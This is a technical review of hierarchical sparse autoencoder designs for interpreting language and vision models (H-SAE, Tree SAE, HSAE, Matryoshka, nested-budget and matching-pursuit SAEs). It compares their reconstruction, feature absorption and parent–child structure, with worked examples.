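The children would probably help on most data. Some error remains after the 32 parents contribute, and each small dictionary can remove a little of it along the best of its 16 directions. This only requires the remaining error to depend in some way on which parents are active. It may do so because a concept has subtypes, as dogs have breeds, or because a feature varies in ways that a single atom can't capture. Muchane and colleagues mention an earlier design, the Switch SAE, that also sends each input to small expert dictionaries. Its inventors wanted only better reconstruction for the same compute, and they found that the atoms did not cluster in any particular way.

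Muchane and colleagues are wary of the reconstruction result too, because many changes to an SAE improve reconstruction by sacrificing interpretability. They find the gate somewhat reassuring, since it makes the extra capacity available only under active parents, but they ran two further tests.

The first-letter test for feature absorption measures how much of a trained first-letter classifier's signal a single latent fails to capture. The H-SAE showed less absorption than the flat SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionaries got wider. A plausible reason is that the child latents capture details that would otherwise push the top-level latents to specialize.

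The other test checked for duplicate latents, such as separate ones for the English and French full stops. Muchane and colleagues had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and they listed the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. For each pair of languages, they counted the latents that appeared in only one of the two lists, which gives a score from 0 (identical lists) to 16 (no shared latents). For English and French, the H-SAE averaged 8.4 and the flat SAE 9.8, so the two lists shared about 3.8 latents with the H-SAE and 3.1 with the flat SAE. The H-SAE scored lower for all six pairs of languages, by 1.3 to 1.8.

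Neither test checks whether a child is a more specific version of its parent. Muchane and colleagues rely on examples to show that. In one H-SAE, a parent for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who", and in another, a parent for airports has a child for American airports. Other children are related to their parents only by topic or place, such as "divorce" and "engagement" under "marriage", and "Stanford" under "Bay Area". A parent for tokens that sound like "pay" and its child for the spelling "Pey" were both active on a token from the name of the cartoonist who created the Smurfs. If these trees reflect structure in the activations, that structure is looser than the animal taxonomy that motivated the design.

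The trials on word vectors also suggest that the architecture can't produce a readable tree by itself. After whitening, the H-SAE learned sensible features, such as a parent for US states with a child for Midwestern ones, although most children were only weakly active. Without whitening, its features had no coherent meaning. Muchane and colleagues conclude that an error measure other than Euclidean distance might make dictionaries much easier to interpret, but their frontier for layer 20 uses Euclidean distance.

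### The Tree SAE: one dictionary with a gate

Cao and colleagues arranged the latents of a single dictionary in layers (layers of the tree, not of the network), with the most general latents in the first. Every latent has a parent in some earlier layer, or else the root, an imaginary node that is always active. If $z_c(x)$ is the code that the encoder computes for latent $c$, the code that the decoder receives is

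$$z_c^*(x)=\begin{cases} z_c(x) & \text{if the parent of } c \text{ is the root,}\\[2pt] z_c(x)\,\mathbf{1}\big[z^*_{p(c)}(x)>0\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A latent in the fourth layer may therefore need a chain of active ancestors. Training uses the Matryoshka SAE's nested loss, with the tree layers as prefixes.

A fixed tree wastes latents, because a child whose parent is rarely active gets almost no training. Cao and colleagues therefore reassign children during training, at first every 3,000 steps and later less often. They give each parent $p$ a capacity $C_p$, the total training loss on the inputs that activate it. Each of the parent's $k_p$ children has a share $C_p/k_p$, and the algorithm makes the smallest share as large as possible by assigning children one at a time, always to the parent with the largest $C_p/(k_p+1)$. With capacities of 12, 5 and 2 and four children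 to place, the first parent gets three children, the second gets one and the third gets none. The algorithm then fills the vacancies with latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. The rule moves unused latents to where the error is without using meaning, so it could reduce error on data of any structure.

The main experiments used 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection, and activations from layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Every dictionary had 24,576 latents. To set the number of active latents in each layer, Cao and colleagues measured the averages in Matryoshka SAEs with the same layer sizes and rounded them:

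| Tree | Latents per layer | Active per layer at L0 = 32 | Active per layer at L0 = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6,144 / 18,432 | 26 / 6 | 69 / 11 |
| Four layers | 1,536 / 3,072 / 9,216 / 10,752 | 21 / 5 / 4 / 2 | 56 / 11 / 7 / 6 |

Latents in the first layer have only the root above them, so the gate never affects them. They make up 81% of the active latents in the two-layer tree at L0 = 32 and 86% at L0 = 80. Even in the four-layer tree, the gate doesn't affect about two thirds of the active latents, so the restriction is much looser than the name suggests. It also limits reconstruction less than it would if parents were active only to enable their children, because the parents account for most of the reconstruction. In the two-layer tree at L0 = 32, at most 6 of the 26 active parents can have an active child on a typical input.

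The Tree SAE beat the TopK SAE on downstream loss as well as variance explained. It also reconstructed better than the Matryoshka SAE, though a dictionary that uses matching pursuit reconstructed best of all. The comparison with the Matryoshka SAE is informative because the two designs share the nested loss, the layer sizes and, approximately, the number of active latents in each layer. The Tree SAE mainly adds the gate and the reassignment of children. A gate can't lower the best achievable error, so the gain most likely comes from the training procedure and perhaps the slightly richer encoder.

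Two details of the training support the same conclusion. Halfway through, Cao and colleagues moved all the remaining dead latents to the root, where they could activate freely. This improved reconstruction, so removing the gate helped, at least for those latents. They also used an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents on the error that the active ones leave. In the main experiments, they applied it only to the first layer of the tree because this gave better reconstruction, even though it left more latents dead.

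In a separate trial with the auxiliary loss at every layer, reassignment brought the share of dead latents in a four-layer tree close to zero, while 8% of the third layer stayed dead without reassignment. But the dictionaries in the main comparison have many dead latents compared with other SAEs. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation, attribute it to the rigid structure and suggest a softer gate. The Tree SAE therefore achieved its better frontier with fewer working atoms than its nominal width, which makes extra capacity an even less likely explanation.

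### False parents, and a test that can also pass them

Coverage alone can link unrelated latents, as the pairing of time expressions with political parties showed. The problem is not specific to gated trees: in a Matryoshka SAE, Cao and colleagues found a pair with 98% coverage and no common meaning. Their geometric test is meant to filter out such cases. If $d_c^*$ is the direction that the linear classifier gives for the child's concept, the pair scores

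$$S(p,c)=\min\big(d_c^{*\top}d_c,\;d_c^{*\top}d_p\big),$$

where $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the atoms of the parent and child. In flat TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage also tended to pass this test more often, so coverage is not worthless.

Using alignment alone to choose parents also leads to mistakes. The atom of a latent that detects "Monday" aligned better with the atom of a latent for number prefixes, which is active on tokens like "Mon" and "Poly", than with the atom of its true parent, the latent for time expressions. Coverage helps here because a parent has to be general enough to be active wherever its child is.

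Cao and colleagues then sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and counted the parent–child pairs with good coverage in which both atoms ranked among the five best aligned with the child's concept. Tree SAEs had substantially more of these pairs than TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs. Pairs recorded in the tree were slightly more reliable than pairs found by searching for correlated latents. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time.

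Part of this success comes from the design. The gate guarantees coverage, and a calculation by Cao and colleagues shows that the nested loss encourages alignment. Suppose the parent and child atoms are orthogonal unit vectors, with cosines $S_p$ and $S_c$ to the child's true concept, and that the codes are the best possible. The ordinary and nested losses on that concept are then

$$L_{\text{flat}}=1-S_p^2-S_c^2,\qquad L_{\text{nested}}=2-2S_p^2-S_c^2 .$$

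The ordinary loss reaches zero when the child does all the work and the parent is irrelevant ($S_p=0$, $S_c=1$). The nested loss is still 1 in that case, because the first layer has to reconstruct the concept too. It therefore pulls the parent's atom towards the child's concept. (Taken literally, it pulls too far, since the nested loss in this small model is lowest when the parent copies the child's concept exactly and the child has nothing left to do.)

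A pair can even pass both tests without a real category behind it. Take two unrelated concepts with orthogonal unit directions $u$ and $v$ that are equally frequent and never occur together. Make $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ the atom of a parent, and give it two children with the atoms $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt{2}$. The parent and the first child rebuild $u$ perfectly, since

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}=u,$$

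and the parent and the second child rebuild $v$ in the same way. Coverage is perfect, and every atom has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept it helps to rebuild.

The nested loss doesn't prevent this. A parent halfway between $u$ and $v$ leaves the same total error in the first layer as a parent equal to $u$, and only the halfway parent can open the gate for both children. It requires two active latents where a flat dictionary needs one, which may make such parents less likely when L0 is low. So the two tests are good at rejecting accidental pairs like "weekdays" and "Republican", but a dictionary could still pass them if its general category is an artifact of its own training.

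### The HSAE: four linked dictionaries

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four JumpReLU SAEs side by side on 100 million activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs had 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, each with a target L0 of 50. Every 5,000 training steps, the algorithm links each latent to a parent, the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder row. It leaves the worst-matching 20% without a parent, since some latents may not belong in any tree.

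The links affect training in two ways. Write $f_i(x)$ for the contribution of latent $i$, its code times its atom, and $C(p)$ for the set of children of $p$. One extra loss term is

$$\Big\lVert f_p(x)-\sum_{c\in C(p)}f_c(x)\Big\rVert^2,$$

which encourages the contribution of a parent to equal the sum of its children's contributions. It has a weight of only 0.01. The other mechanism swaps contributions at random: about 5% of the time, training replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's, and the smaller SAE has to reconstruct the activation with this mixture. (The printed formula has the two probabilities the wrong way round, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

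Outside these random swaps, each SAE reconstructs the activation by itself, so a parent and its child never contribute to the same reconstruction. On a bird, "animal" may be active in a small SAE and "bird" in a larger one, but they describe the same activation at different levels of detail and are not added together. There is also no gate, so a child can be active without its parent. An L0 of 50 at one level doesn't count active ancestors at other levels. Each level is an ordinary SAE trained with extra terms, which can't reduce its lowest achievable error.

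For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained four independent SAEs of the same sizes and linked their latents afterwards by the same similarity rule. Absorption in the table is the share of the first-letter signal lost to absorption, so lower is better:

| Latents | Variance explained, HSAE | Variance explained, flat | Absorption, HSAE | Absorption, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.612 | 0.613 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
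| 4,096 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 8,192 | 0.685 | 0.684 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| 16,384 | 0.710 | 0.712 | 0.078 | 0.156 |

Reconstruction was practically the same at every size, but in the two largest dictionaries the HSAE had about half as much absorption. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. At 16,384 latents, for example, the HSAE did better when a classifier could use only a few latents (0.873 against 0.855) but slightly worse at removing spurious correlations (0.324 against 0.338).

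The links themselves differ more. Luo and colleagues measured how often a parent is active when its child is, which is the coverage ratio again. They also predicted that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, and counted the mismatches with the parent's actual activity. The table gives averages over all levels, with the HSAE first and the flat SAEs second:

| Activations | L0 | Variance explained | Parent active, given child | Mismatches |
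|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 50 | 0.759 / 0.759 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 50 | 0.713 / 0.714 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 80 | 0.743 / 0.743 | 0.749 / 0.634 | 36.2 / 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 100 | 0.757 / 0.758 | 0.747 / 0.619 | 46.3 / 78.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 50 | 0.729 / 0.727 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
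| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 50 | 0.988 / 0.988 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

Two sets of dictionaries trained on the same activations can thus have the same frontier but different amounts of measured hierarchy. Since the activations are the same, the difference comes from training, and the variance explained doesn't indicate which dictionaries have the better-connected tree. High variance explained doesn't guarantee a well-connected tree either. In the last row, both kinds of dictionary explain almost 99% of the variance on Qwen3-4B, yet a child's parent is active only about a third of the time.

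Luo and colleagues gave a language model examples of the tokens that activated each of two linked latents and asked it whether one concept was a special case of the other. The answer was yes much more often for pairs from the HSAE than for pairs from the flat SAEs, which supports the ranking.

In the flat SAEs at layer 13 and L0 = 50, the parent was active in 66% of the cases where its child was, although nothing in training had connected them. This could partly reflect hierarchy in the activations, but part of it is mechanical, because the algorithm links latents with similar encoder rows, which give high scores to the same inputs. The HSAE uses the same rule, so its advantage of about 11 percentage points is a fairer measure of what joint training adds.

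Most of that improvement comes from the extra loss term. Removing it raised mismatches at layer 13 from 21.3 to 29.7, while removing the random swaps raised them only to 22.2. Giving every latent a parent, including the worst-matching 20%, raised them to 24.0. Luo and colleagues see this last increase as support for a partial tree, but adding the weakest links to an average would probably worsen it anyway.

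The equal frontiers are also weak evidence for the "matches" version of the inference because Luo and colleagues chose the settings partly to make them equal. When they increased the weight of the extra term or the rate of random swaps, parent and child became better aligned, but variance explained eventually fell. They then picked values that kept reconstruction as high as possible. With a constraint this light, a match does little to test whether the data fit the constraint.

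The loss under stronger settings isn't evidence against hierarchy either, because the extra term fits a true hierarchy badly. Return to the animal example, in which a bird produces the activation $v_A+v_B$. If the parent contributes $v_A$ and its only active child contributes $v_A+v_B$, both are correct, but the extra term equals

$$\lVert v_A-(v_A+v_B)\rVert^2=\lVert v_B\rVert^2 .$$

The penalty falls on exactly what distinguishes a bird from animals in general, so a large weight would push the two SAEs to lose that distinction, even on data with a perfect tree structure.

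### What the hierarchy scores leave out

In all three designs, measuring how much hierarchy a dictionary has requires deciding what to count. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose a list of requirements for a hierarchy and a score for each. A child should be more specific than its parent, siblings should resemble one another, and the parent should be active whenever the child is. An active parent should often have an active child. When both are active, the parent should usually be at least as strong as the child, and the two should grow stronger together.

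The architecture alone can determine some of these scores. The gate fixes coverage, and the H-SAE also selects a child for every active parent, so its refinement score would be close to perfect by construction, even though many of the children it selected on word vectors were barely active. These scores can be useful for comparing dictionaries without gates, but for a gated dictionary they reflect the rule its designers chose.

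The requirements on strength are harder to build into a design, and checking them reveals a form of absorption that coverage misses. In the proof about feature absorption, the parent latent has the value $1-\delta$ on a bird, so coverage stays at 100% until $\delta$ reaches 1. At $\delta=0.9$, the "animal" latent has a tenth of its proper value on birds and contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction, but it still opens the gate for "bird". Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. They applied their scores to current SAE designs trained on visual data and found that both soft and complete absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies.

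## Nested losses and sequential encoders: designs and results

Some dictionaries are called "hierarchical" although they don't record a parent for any latent. The Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and trains the early ones to reconstruct activations without the later ones. Other designs train one dictionary to work with many different numbers of active latents, or choose latents one at a time. The design with the best reconstruction scores worst on the tests for general features.

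### Matryoshka SAEs

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained their main dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each has 65,536 latents and contains five nested dictionaries, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The nested loss adds their five reconstruction errors with equal weight. BatchTopK picks the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each nested dictionary uses those within its range. An active latent among the first 2,048 therefore contributes to all five reconstructions, and one among the last 34,816 to only one.

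The animal example shows how this discourages absorption. The full dictionary reconstructs a bird perfectly whatever the degree of absorption $\delta$. But a nested dictionary that contains "animal" and not "bird" misses $\delta v_A+v_B$, so absorption raises its error on every bird from 1 to $1+\delta^2$. If both latents lie between the same two cut-offs, however, no nested dictionary contains one without the other, and absorption adds no reconstruction error. More than half of the latents lie beyond the last cut-off.

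Bussmann and colleagues first tried the loss on synthetic data from a small tree, with 20 latents in 20 dimensions. Parent latents in the ordinary SAE became inactive when their children were active, but those in the Matryoshka SAE stayed active. Its atoms also matched the true directions, apart from small errors.

A similar difference appeared in a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. A flat SAE with 300 latents had one latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and also a latent for female names without such exceptions.

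Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were compared with flat SAEs that other researchers had trained on the same data in the same order. At L0 = 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance and the flat BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. On the first-letter test, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the flat SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the flat SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less variance at every L0, but their downstream loss was comparable, especially at larger L0.

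The flat SAEs also reconstructed better at smaller sizes. Bussmann and colleagues trained a flat SAE to match each nested dictionary in size and sparsity, and every flat SAE explained more variance than its counterpart, as one would expect if training works well. In a separate Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, the first 2,304, a sixteenth of the dictionary, supplied 22 of the 32 latents active on an average input.

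Their experiments with the loss itself are more informative, because they change how strongly training favours general latents while the activations stay the same. A BatchTopK SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with a single group of latents, so the number of groups works as a dial between the two:

| Variant | Reconstruction, measured by downstream loss | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups instead of five | Better | Worse |
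| Ten groups instead of five | Much worse | Slightly better |
| Five groups, less weight on the small ones | Better, about equal to BatchTopK | Worse |

In each case, one measure improved while the other worsened. These runs used 200 million training tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues report that the gap in downstream loss between their method and BatchTopK disappears with more training, a larger L0 and a larger dictionary.

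A gap in explained variance between the flat and nested SAEs doesn't by itself show whether the activations are hierarchical, and neither would the absence of one. The inference from the frontier, applied in reverse, would count the nested SAE's two missing points against hierarchy. But Bussmann and colleagues expected the gap, because the nested loss stops the dictionary from saving active latents by absorbing general ones. That saving is easiest when one feature is nested in another, so part of the flat SAE's lead may come from nested features in the activations. The lead doesn't prove that such features exist, since the short dictionaries would compete with the full one for the early latents on almost any data.

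The absorption scores are better evidence about what the dictionaries learned, but they cover only one kind of relation, between a token and its first letter. Researchers knew in advance which tokens belonged to each letter's group. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on a model trained on chess games, where they could compare latents with known features of the board. At L0 values above 150, the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's small activations, which have only 512 dimensions.

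Later work reports worse absorption scores. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a mean absorption fraction of 0.22 for its Matryoshka baseline, with a spread of 0.16, and about two latents per letter. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. If the order of the latents reflected a taxonomy in the activations, we would expect to find roughly the same general features every time.

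### Nesting budgets instead of concepts

A second Matryoshka SAE shares the name but nests something else. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, worked on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a common space. Their loss reconstructs each vector several times from the whole dictionary, with a different limit on the number of active latents each time:

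$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_{k_i}\rVert^2,\qquad k_i=2^i .$$

Here $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ uses the $k_i$ highest-scoring latents, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or larger for small $k_i$. After training, the SAE can use every latent with a positive score, with no limit on their number.

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, use nearly the same idea for language models and call it HierarchicalTopK. Their loss averages the errors for every budget from 1 to $K$:

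$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert x-\hat{x}_j\rVert^2 .$$

The latents active at a budget of 8 are always among those active at a budget of 16. Zaigrajew and colleagues interpret the small budgets as capturing coarse concepts and the larger ones as adding detail. However, the order in which latents are added depends on the input. On a photograph of a corgi, the "corgi" latent may score highest and the "dog" latent second, so the specific concept comes first. The loss does not assign "dog" to a more general level than "corgi".

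Small budgets can even favour the merged atoms that absorption produces. Suppose that all animals in the data are birds, fish or mammals, in equal numbers. Each activation is $v_A$ plus a direction for its kind, all orthogonal and of length 1. One dictionary has a latent for $v_A$ and one for each kind's own direction. The other has three merged atoms, such as $v_A+v_{\text{bird}}$, each active only on its own kind. The table gives the average squared error per animal, first for a loss that nests dictionaries (the first latent, then all of them) and then for a loss that nests budgets (one active latent, then two):

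| Dictionary | Nested dictionaries | Nested budgets |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" first, then the three kinds | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Three merged atoms, "bird" first | 1.33 + 0 = 1.33 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

With nested dictionaries, the general latent has the lower loss because one early latent has to represent all animals, whereas nested budgets favor the merged atoms because one active latent has to reconstruct a whole animal. The advantage of merged atoms should be weaker in real activations, which contain many features at once, but Balagansky and colleagues found a sign of it in their SAE, where more latents were only rarely active. They suggest that the loss trains each latent to be the strongest one on some inputs, which allows an accurate reconstruction even with a budget of 1.

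#### The frontier claims

Zaigrajew and colleagues claim a new best frontier between reconstruction and sparsity for CLIP. They measure sparsity by the share of latents that are *zero*, which they call $L_0$, so higher means sparser. The figures below are for ImageNet images and dictionaries with 6,144 latents:

| Dictionary | Share at zero | Implied active latents | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
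| Penalty method, weaker penalty | 55.3% | 2,746 | 0.002 |
| Penalty method, stronger penalty | 64.9% | 2,157 | 0.004 |
| Nested budgets, equal weights | 74.8% | 1,548 | 0.002 |
| Nested budgets, more weight on small ones | 82.9% | 1,051 | 0.007 |
| TopK, $k=256$ | 90.0% | 614 | 0.011 |
| TopK, $k=64$ | 95.0% | 307 | 0.172 |

With equal weights, the nested SAE is sparser than both dictionaries trained with the older penalty, and its error is no higher. The comparison with TopK is less clear because no two rows have the same sparsity. The nested SAEs reconstruct better than TopK but use more latents. The reported sparsity for TopK is also inconsistent with its settings. With $k=256$, at most 256 latents can be active, which is 4.2% of the dictionary, not the reported 10%. If TopK does use 256 latents, the sparser nested SAE uses about four times as many and leaves 0.7% of the variance unexplained,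 compared with 1.1% for TopK.

A CLIP vector in this experiment has only 768 coordinates. About a thousand atoms that point in sufficiently varied directions can rebuild *any* such vector exactly, so an error below 1% at this level is little evidence about the structure of the vectors. In a fairer test, Zaigrajew and colleagues trained nested SAEs on two budgets, 128 and 256, and compared them with TopK SAEs at those budgets. They again report a better frontier for the nested SAEs, with a larger advantage when the dictionary is wider. Dead latents may explain part of this advantage, since at least 5% of latents were dead in the TopK SAEs and under 1% in the nested ones.

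Balagansky and colleagues compare dictionaries at equal L0. They trained one HierarchicalTopK SAE with $K=128$ on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens and 65,536 latents, and separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs for budgets of 32, 64 and 128. The HierarchicalTopK SAE matched or beat the separately trained ones at all three budgets. The TopK SAE at $k=64$ explained 85.8% of the variance. Computing the loss on every eighth budget gave the same results as computing it on all of them, but computing it on every 64th budget made reconstruction clearly worse below $k=128$.

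This result is useful to anyone who wants one SAE instead of three, but it isn't evidence of hierarchy, because the design imposes no relation between latents and none was tested for. Nested budgets, like nested dictionaries, can't lower the best achievable error at any one budget. Where HierarchicalTopK did better, the separate SAEs must have failed to reach that minimum in training or generalized worse to new data.

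HierarchicalTopK differs most clearly from the other SAEs when the budget changes after training. When Balagansky and colleagues lowered the budget of a TopK or BatchTopK SAE trained at $k=128$, many more of its latents became nearly inactive, with less than one activation per 100,000 tokens. HierarchicalTopK kept more of its latents in use. They were also about as easy for a language model to explain at a budget of 128 as at 32, while the latents of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 were harder to explain than those of SAEs trained at 32. However, a BatchTopK SAE kept improving beyond 128 active latents, up to 512.

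### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead of the loss. Their matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) chooses one atom at a time, using a greedy algorithm from signal processing. It starts from the remainder $r^{(0)}=x-b$ and repeats three operations, with atoms of length 1:

$$j=\arg\max_i\, d_i^{\top}r^{(t)},\qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j+d_j^{\top}r^{(t)},\qquad r^{(t+1)}=r^{(t)}-\big(d_j^{\top}r^{(t)}\big)d_j .$$

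That is, it finds the atom that best fits the remainder, adds the fit to that atom's code, and subtracts the atom's contribution.

Take a tiny dictionary with the atoms $(1,0,0)$ for "dog", $(0.8,0.6,0)$ for "wolf" and $(0,0,1)$ for "indoors". A dog indoors produces the activation $(3,0,1)$. Scored against the atoms, "dog" gets 3, "wolf" gets 2.4 and "indoors" gets 1. An encoder that keeps the top two of these scores picks "dog" and "wolf" and misses "indoors" altogether. Matching pursuit picks "dog" and subtracts it, which leaves $(0,0,1)$. The score of "wolf" drops to 0, and the second step picks "indoors". (An ordinary SAE has encoder rows that can differ from its atoms, so it can learn to avoid this particular mistake, but the same rows have to serve every input.)

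#### Conditional orthogonality

The argument that matching pursuit suits hierarchies starts from the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, with its right angles between levels. Costa and colleagues call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if every concept has a level in a hierarchy and

$$d_i^{\top}d_j=0\quad\text{whenever } i \text{ and } j \text{ are on different levels.}$$

Concepts on the same level may overlap. For example, "dog" and "wolf" can have similar atoms, while both atoms are perpendicular to the one for "animal". An ordinary SAE has no distinction between levels.

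They prove that after each step of matching pursuit, the remainder is orthogonal to the atom just chosen. The proof takes one line, since $d_j$ has length 1:

$$d_j^{\top}r^{(t+1)}=d_j^{\top}r^{(t)}-\big(d_j^{\top}r^{(t)}\big)\,d_j^{\top}d_j=0 .$$

This is weaker than conditional orthogonality in two ways. After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the atom just picked. But the next atom need not be orthogonal to that atom, and the remainder may stop being orthogonal to it after the next step. Both happen on the activation $(4,1,0)$ with the same dictionary. The first step picks "dog" and leaves $(0,1,0)$. The second picks "wolf", whose atom has a cosine of 0.8 with "dog", and leaves $(-0.48,0.64,0)$, which is no longer orthogonal to "dog".

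Costa and colleagues acknowledge the second limit and report that, in practice, remainders are often nearly orthogonal to all the atoms chosen so far. But the proof holds for any unit atoms and any activation, including random noise, so it can't be evidence that the activations have levels.

#### Results on a synthetic tree

Costa and colleagues tested the SAEs on a tree with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When a parent was active, each of its children was active 20% of the time, but siblings were never active together. The researchers made atoms on different levels orthogonal and varied how similar siblings were.

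With orthogonal siblings, the ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, while the MP-SAE recovered the atoms and codes exactly. The MP-SAE also recovered both levels when siblings had a correlation of 0.3. At 0.6 it began to trade off between the two levels, and at 0.9 it kept the levels separate but got the similarity between siblings wrong.

The comparison did not control for sparsity. Costa and colleagues trained the other SAEs to an average of 1.36 active latents, the true value for this tree. The MP-SAE had no target and could continue until almost nothing remained of the activation or until its set of active latents stopped changing. It therefore had no sparsity target to meet by merging a parent with a child, and the absorption that this experiment found in the other SAEs is mainly a response to such targets.

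The Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption in some runs but gave siblings negative correlations that the data didn't have. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose a parent has direction $v$ and its children add $b_1$, $b_2$ or $b_3$, all orthogonal and of length 1. The first nested dictionary contains only the parent, and the second contains all four latents. Let the parent's code be 1 and tilt its atom towards the children, to $v+s(b_1+b_2+b_3)$. This helps the first dictionary on the 60% of inputs with a child and hurts both dictionaries on the 40% without one. Child latents can correct the tilt when they are active, so the total loss per input is

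$$0.6\,(1-2s+3s^2)+0.4\,(3s^2)+0.4\,(3s^2)=0.6-1.2s+4.2s^2 .$$

The minimum is at $s=1/7$, not at the true direction, $s=0$. The first child's atom is then $\tfrac67 b_1-\tfrac17 b_2-\tfrac17 b_3$, and its cosine with a sibling is about $-0.29$. So even on a perfect tree, the nested loss makes the full reconstruction somewhat less accurate and slightly distorts the atoms. The results on larger synthetic trees showed that it can still do better than a flat SAE that loses the parent on every child.

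#### Results on vision models

Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer) on ImageNet, using 25 times as many latents as dimensions. At comparable sparsity, the MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs on all four models. They take this as indirect evidence of features that an ordinary one-pass encoder can't detect.

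The MP-SAE also has an advantage built into its encoder. Each step changes the error by a known amount,

$$\lVert r^{(t+1)}\rVert^2=\lVert r^{(t)}\rVert^2-\big(d_j^{\top}r^{(t)}\big)^2 ,$$

so an extra step can never increase it. In the experiments with DINOv2, the MP-SAE kept improving as the number of active latents grew beyond the training value, while TopK SAEs could get worse. Again, the formula holds for activations of any structure.

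Costa and colleagues then measured how much atoms overlap, using the largest total overlap between any one atom and a group of others. The MP-SAE's whole dictionary had *more* overlap than those of the other SAEs, but the atoms it used together had less. They attribute this to conditional orthogonality. A simpler explanation is that the encoder rarely chooses near-copies of an atom it has already subtracted, because they have almost nothing left to fit. This would produce many similar atoms that seldom occur together, whether or not the activations are hierarchical.

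Another of their findings is harder to explain by the greedy rule alone. On CLIP vectors for images and their captions, most latents of ordinary SAEs responded only to images or only to captions, while many latents of the MP-SAE responded to both. This may well make it a better tool for finding concepts that images and text share, but such concepts need not form a tree. Costa and colleagues call the MP-SAE a tool suited to one class of structures and stress that they didn't design it as a "superior" architecture. They warn that it may fit flat or entangled structures poorly.

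### One set of dictionaries, two rankings

Cao and colleagues compared these designs on GPT-2 small. They capped the number of active latents for the MP-SAE and plotted its results at the average number it used.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained and downstream loss | MP-SAE | Tree SAE | Matryoshka, TopK |
| Absorption and splitting of first-letter features | Tree SAE, Matryoshka | TopK | MP-SAE |
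| Overlap between atoms | Matryoshka, then Tree SAE | TopK | MP-SAE |
| Ease of explaining latents | Tree SAE, Matryoshka | TopK (close behind) | MP-SAE |

The MP-SAE was significantly worse than the flat TopK SAE on both absorption and splitting, and its latents became harder to explain as more of them were active. Someone who judged by the frontier would choose the MP-SAE as the dictionary that best fits a hierarchy in the activations, but it would be the last choice by the other measures. The Tree SAE did well on both the frontier and the other measures, so good reconstruction is compatible with good general features but doesn't indicate them.

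The contrast with the synthetic tree, where the MP-SAE showed no absorption, probably comes from the greedy rule. Suppose a dictionary contains $v_A$ for "animal", $v_B$ for what is specific to birds, and the merged atom $(v_A+v_B)/\sqrt2$. A bird is represented as $v_A+v_B$, so the first two atoms each score 1 and the merged atom scores 1.41. Matching pursuit picks the merged atom, which leaves no residual, and the "animal" latent stays inactive. Under a cap on active latents, as in the GPT-2 experiments, this also frees a step for another atom. The synthetic tree had no cap, and the strengths of parent and child varied independently, so one merged atom couldn't fit every case.

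The MP-SAE also fell well behind the Tree SAE in Cao and colleagues' count of parent–child pairs, which isn't limited to spelling. This matters because first letters may be a poor test for the MP-SAE, since Costa and colleagues had in mind concepts like "animal" and "dog", with right angles between levels.

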